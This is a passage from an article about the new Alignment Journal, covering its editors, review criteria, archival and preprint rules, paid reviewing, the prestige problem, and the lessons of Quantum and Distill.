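Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the journal's operations. Eight senior editors make the decisions about papers and usually recruit another researcher to lead each review. Several of them hold university posts, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford and Andrew Saxe at University College London. Others are better known within alignment, such as Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on infra-Bayesianism appeared first on the forum and later at COLT. Seven advisers give general guidance but don't handle papers. They include Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

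A paper must meet three criteria. For correctness, its proofs and arguments must be sound, and serious caveats must appear prominently, in the abstract if necessary. For insight, it must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems; a better benchmark score alone is not enough. For value, it should be the most useful thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at the time. The editors do not require strict novelty, so a good synthesis or a translation of ideas between fields can qualify.

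Authors must first post a preprint under their own names on arXiv or one of four other repositories. A forum post isn't enough, so forum authors still have to convert their posts into preprints, which took some people dozens of hours. arXiv doesn't accept unrefereed position papers and surveys in computer science, but the editors make exceptions to the preprint rule for types of paper that the relevant repository does not allow.

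Each published paper is free to read and gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that databases use. Publication is archival. The editors will consider a substantial extension of an earlier conference paper, but they give "adding proofs" that the conference version left out as an example of too small a change. "Logical Induction" would not qualify under this rule if it only added the proofs missing from its conference version.

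The editors reject some kinds of work without sending it to reviewers. Their published scope suggests how they would treat common kinds of forum post.

| Kind of post | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about agents or learning, with its proof | Review | This is the centre of the journal's scope |
| A new definition or formal framework | Review | It qualifies if it supports a claim that matters beyond any one model |
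| A failed attempt to formalise an idea | Review, if the author can say why it failed | The editors want more negative results |
| A refutation of a published result | Review | The scope lists refutations by name |
| An explanation of somebody else's theory | Possible | It needs insight, and a plain survey is not enough |
| A research agenda or position essay | Rejection, unless it makes a strong technical or conceptual contribution | A plan alone does not count |
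| A report of what someone found inside a model | Rejection, unless it makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish | The result may concern only that model |
| A benchmark or dataset | Rejection | The editors want principled understanding |

These rules favour forum authors more than most conferences' rules do. Few venues ask for failed formalisations, which forum posts often contain. But a research agenda like Demski's "Learning Normativity" would have to show that its concepts are useful in their own right.

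### The first papers under review

In late October 2026, the Alignment Journal's front page listed four papers under review and no published ones. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had only three, and two of the papers had none. Visitors could volunteer to review, and editors then decided whether they had the right expertise. Riedel and MacKinlay had hoped to take their first submissions in April at the earliest and to publish within about a month of submission, though they expected to be slower at the start.

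Three of the four papers prove theorems about agents. One gives a condition under which a person can safely leave decisions to a panel of AI reviewers, none of which shares that person's goals. Suppose the person values two things equally, while one reviewer cares only about the first and another only about the second. If both must approve, any proposal that passes improves both things, so the person gains. If the rule tolerates one objection, a proposal that adds 1 to the first and takes 5 from the second can pass. The general condition is that the remaining reviewers' goals must still add up to the person's, in a suitable way, after removing any reviewers whose objections the rule would ignore.

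The fourth paper reviews methods for controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations. Its presence on the list shows that the editors will at least send a critical survey to reviewers.

### The argument about prestige and information

When the journal opened to everyone, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, explained its purpose partly in terms of "externalities" of prestige and information. Externalities are effects of a decision on people who take no part in it, and they explain why a field could want a good journal and still not get one if everybody acts alone.

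The managing editors argued that peer review is a public good. A careful referee spends days on a proof, and thousands of readers may benefit, but most journals give the referee neither money nor public recognition, so too few people do it well. A journal also wastes most of the referee's work if it reduces pages of expert comment to a decision to accept or reject. Payment is meant to get the reviewing done, and the review summary is meant to pass on what the referee learned.

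This argument is convincing for alignment theory, where few people can follow a long proof and each careful reading takes a lot of work. A forum comment can also pass on what a reader learned, but nobody has to write one, and the posts that most need an expert reader can get no comments, as happened with the first infra-Bayesianism proofs.

Prestige is harder to create. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, on The Sooty Empiric, describes how the ranking of journals sustains itself. Authors send what they consider their best work to the journals with the best reputations, and some reviewers then hold papers there to a higher standard. An author who sends a strong paper to a new journal helps everyone who publishes there later, but alone bears the disadvantage of its unfamiliar name, which is riskiest for authors without tenure.

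The editors hope to start the process with awards. They would keep the bar for acceptance fairly modest and mark the best work with labels that outsiders can understand, such as "Editor's Selection" or "Paper of the Year". They admit that this would give editors more control over prestige, through decisions that are less transparent and harder for authors to appeal. It would also make ordinary acceptance less valuable on a CV, because a committee could see which papers got no award.

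### Reasons an author might hesitate

A hiring committee cannot yet learn much from a publication in the Alignment Journal. The journal has no record of published or rejected papers, and its managing editors had not settled on a target acceptance rate when they set out their plans. The DOI helps people find a paper, and the names on the boards may reassure a computer scientist, but neither shows how strict the reviewers are. A detailed review summary could partly make up for this, since the committee could read it instead of relying only on the journal's name.

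Journals in small fields also face suspicion about the ties between their authors and their publishers. In *When the Best Home for a Paper Is Not the Highest-Ranked Journal*, Ros Velasco (2026) describes the experience of the *Journal of Boredom Studies*, which she co-founded and which began in 2021. When its editors apply to major indexing databases, they are repeatedly told that too many of its authors belong to the society that publishes it. Ros Velasco answers that people in a young field naturally know one another, organise conferences together and review one another's work. The Alignment Journal is likely to meet the same objection, because its editors, advisers and first authors overlap with the people who attend ILIAD. Its editors plan to look for reviewers in neighbouring disciplines and will normally invite at most one reviewer whom the author suggested.

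Archival status makes the choice riskier. A theorist with a new theorem about bandits can publish it at COLT, which every learning theorist knows, or in the Alignment Journal, but not in both. The managing editors conceded that some authors would be reluctant to take the risk and would lose the benefit of the reviews. They chose archival status anyway because academics respect archival publications more and because readers can then find one definitive version. That is probably the right choice in the long run for authors who want academic credit, since a journal whose papers count only as workshop papers would not solve forum authors' problem. In the first years, though, the authors with the best alternatives have the least reason to submit.

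Submissions are also visible during review, so anyone can work out later that a paper was rejected or withdrawn. The editors reply that people can already guess this when a paper appears in a lesser venue, and that some machine-learning conferences publish their rejections. Most of the opinions they had heard were favourable, though some were not.

Paying reviewers is unusual enough to raise questions of its own. The managing editors suggested a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 more for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the summary. Someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper in two weeks, and also wrote the summary, would earn

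\[
2\times(\$100+20\times\$20)+2\times\$100+\$300=\$1{,}500 .
\]

The page count leaves out appendices, where theorists usually put their proofs. Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper has 83 pages, of which about 12 are main text. A standard review of it would earn a base fee of $340, compared with $1,760 if every page counted. The managing editors expected to need special rules for long appendices. Without such rules, reviewers would be paid for reading the part of a theory paper that conference referees already read.

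The same editors worried that outsiders might see paid review as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money, and that an editor who decides which reviews are excellent might favour friends. Some reviewers, such as government employees and foreign students on certain visas, can't accept payment at all. They can ask the journal to donate the fee to charity, though the editors know that this is a weaker incentive. The editors defend the cost by estimating that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on its reviews would add 1.5% to 6%. They describe the payments as an experiment that they will change or abandon if it goes wrong.

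AI systems could take over some of the checking. The journal plans to let authors and reviewers use them freely, and may give reviewers a specialised AI report after they submit their own. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, organisers gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review, for less than $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones at finding technical errors, but the AI was poor at judging novelty and importance. If that pattern holds for alignment theory, human reviewers will be most useful for judging whether a definition is worth having.

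Philosophers have a separate reason to hesitate. When the journal was first announced, a reader asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, including work whose ideas were still unclear to its own author, and said that most of the key questions in alignment were of this kind. An organiser answered that a new journal in a mathematical field takes a risk by publishing work with less objective standards, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it early on. The journal would also need an editor who could judge such papers. But the organiser saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for examples of papers it should publish.

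The scope that followed is a compromise. It includes moral philosophy, decision theory and conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong", and one senior editor, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher. An essay whose author is still working out its concepts will probably have to stay on a forum, where readers can help.

### Quantum, Distill and the work of running a journal

The editors' most encouraging precedent is Quantum, a physics journal about ten years old that referees papers hosted on arXiv. They consider it probably the most successful new physics journal in the past 20 years. Volunteers run it, and authors pay a fee of about $700 that they can easily get waived. One of its reviewers reported that the papers were of reasonable quality and that bad submissions had not overwhelmed the journal, apparently because editors turn them away early. However, many physics departments already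 employed quantum information researchers who could vouch for the journal to their colleagues, and alignment theory has far fewer such people.

The ILIAD organisers took inspiration from Distill, an online machine-learning journal known for beautiful, interactive explanations, but its history is also a warning. The journal stopped publishing in 2021, when its volunteer editors were worn out. They had spent much of their time helping authors improve articles, which also made it awkward to judge those articles impartially. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel intended to separate mentoring from editorial decisions once the proceedings grew. The Alignment Journal has dropped interactive articles for now, and has staff for its software and operations.

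The journal's senior editors will still do much of the work, and its plans provide payment for reviewers but not for editors. Their workload can grow if the journal succeeds. *(Another) Call for Editors at the Open Journal of Astrophysics!* (telescoper, 2026) reports that submissions to that journal have kept rising over five years, and asks for more volunteers because the editorial board is under strain.

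The Alignment Journal's main grant covers its first year. Its managing editors have promised to keep accepted papers online if the journal closes, so an author would not lose the publication itself. Distill's articles are still online, and researchers still cite them.
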